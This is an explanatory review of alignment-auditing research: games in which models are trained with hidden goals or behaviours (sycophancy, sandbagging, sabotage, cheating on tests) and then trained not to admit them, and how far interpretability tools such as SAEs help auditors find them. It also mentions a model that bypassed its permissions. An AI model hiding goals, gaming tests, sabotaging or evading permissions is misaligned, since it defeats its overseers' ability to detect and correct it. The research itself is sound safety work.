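People did take part in an auditing game that Marks and colleagues published in 2025. One group trained a model to have a hidden goal of pleasing reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Four other teams of researchers then tried to discover the goal, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). SAEs were one of several techniques available in the game.

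As a user study, this has a sample of only four teams. It shows that skilled people can find a planted goal, but the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from 19% to 99%. Four teams are also too few to show which tool made the difference. Suppose two teams had SAEs and won, while the other two had none and lost. If the tool were useless and two teams were going to win anyway, this split would still happen by chance one time in six.

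Researchers can't repeat the game with the same team, because that team already knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) adds that auditors vary in skill and that recruiting enough experts is nearly impossible. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game about models that deliberately underperform on tests. The game had only one team of auditors and ten models, so the researchers could not estimate detection rates. They also warn that a technique that works once everyone knows which models are underperforming might not have helped a team that didn't know.

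Anthropic replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could play the 2025 game many times. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents working in parallel. Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to winning. But Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent. The agent also sometimes struggled in ways a person wouldn't, such as losing track during a long investigation, so a tool that helps it may not help a human auditor.

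### Thirteen sets of tools, fourteen behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test in February 2026. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained them not to admit to the behaviour. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. It had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

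| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's messages, written by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Openings that the model's answers have to start with, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

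The three best tools don't look inside the model, and they worked only with the helper. When the auditor had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than with chat alone. SAEs gave little benefit overall.

The averages hide a clear reversal between two behaviours. The auditor had 64 attempts at each behaviour with each set of tools.

| Hidden behaviour | Chat only | Chat and summaries of earlier conversations |
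|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 found | 41 found |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 found | 37 found |

The summaries helped by 38 percentage points on one behaviour and hurt by 36 on the other. They hurt because the auditor relied on them and asked far fewer questions of its own. Both differences are too large to be explained by chance variation between the auditor's attempts, although each behaviour appeared in only four models. It would therefore be a mistake for an auditor who suspects a particular problem to choose a tool by its average performance.

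SAEs also did much better on some behaviours than their average suggests. When a model was biased against AI regulation, the auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE showed features about AI governance, which led the auditor to ask about policy. But with each of two tools that used a helper model, the auditor found the bias in 15 of 16 attempts. When a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, no tool that used the model's internals helped, but having the model write the user's messages exposed the favouritism in almost every attempt.

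A tool can also reveal the right information without helping the auditor. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the expected tests. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The toxic-comment audit had a similar gap, since the features contained much more information than the auditor used. The auditor here, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, so a stronger one might close some of the gap.

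### Planted behaviours may be too easy to find

Which tools find a planted behaviour can depend on how researchers planted it. Sheshadri and colleagues taught some models their behaviour through documents describing it and others through example conversations. On models that had learned from documents and had milder training against confessing, tools that used the model's internals raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with tougher training against confessing, the auditor did slightly worse with these tools.

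In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues used seven training methods to give small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but how easily tools could detect the quirk still depended strongly on the training method. The most realistic method, which worked the quirk into the data from the model's original training, often made it harder to detect. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of their main results.

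In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues tested whether tools could help a small language model discover another model's secret, such as a forbidden word. In an early draft, tools that read activations worked unrealistically well on the forbidden word because the training data contained little else. After the researchers mixed in unrelated conversations, SAEs still helped in most settings, but usually less than prompts that made the model with the secret start its answer with words like "My secret is".

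### Is it enough to read the conversation?

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) presents a test based on odd things that language models do without special training, rather than on planted behaviours. In one case, the model Gemma read a short program and stated in 26 of 30 attempts that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. The program's misleading parameter names, `max` and `min`, caused the error. After the researchers renamed them `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

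The researchers turned such experiments into a counterfactual simulation task. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated how likely the change was to greatly affect the behaviour. In some conditions it could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations: an SAE; an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations; or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in words.

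None of the tools helped. Across 1,294 proposed changes, they shifted the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Every confidence interval included zero. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the odd behaviour, but the conversation already showed both. The predictor needed the causal link between them, which the natural-language autoencoder gave for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour. This helps explain why the same tools can do well in auditing games. A planted secret appears in the activations as something that doesn't belong in the conversation, so an auditor can spot it without knowing what caused what.

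Tools might still be useful for suggesting causes that nobody has thought of, but in four published cases language models could often guess the cause without them. Karvonen and colleagues took cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for five possible causes. In one case, a model had answered an English question in Russian because its training data paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Someone still has to find out which guess is right, and the tools had failed at that task.

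Reading the answers also worked well for comparing two versions of a model, a common task before a release. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model list the differences between two sets of answers, and compared the results with those of an SAE, which processed the same answers through a separate model. The two methods were about equally accurate, but they described differences at different levels. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model reported that the newer one used more tables, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which make up those tables. The SAE's description might suit an engineer whose software fails on certain symbols, while the language model's might suit someone deciding whether customers will like the update.

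### Deciding whether to release a model

Anthropic uses tools like these in the safety reports it publishes with new models. In a blog post about their results, Karvonen and colleagues discuss one report's claim that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". The claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it viewed the bypass differently. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on tools that read activations are only suggestive, and that researchers should test these claims by changing the prompt or the activations where they can. They also note that the tools may be more informative in the safety reports, which cover more complex behaviours than their test did.

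Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested an entire audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. One person working with an AI agent examined five models, identified the three that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and did not flag the two harmless ones. The result is encouraging for obvious sabotage, which nobody had trained the models to hide, but it doesn't show how much any one tool contributed. Most of the case studies in Anthropic's safety reports don't show this either, because they don't compare the findings with those of someone who only read the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that future investigations separate what the conversation already showed from what only the tool revealed.
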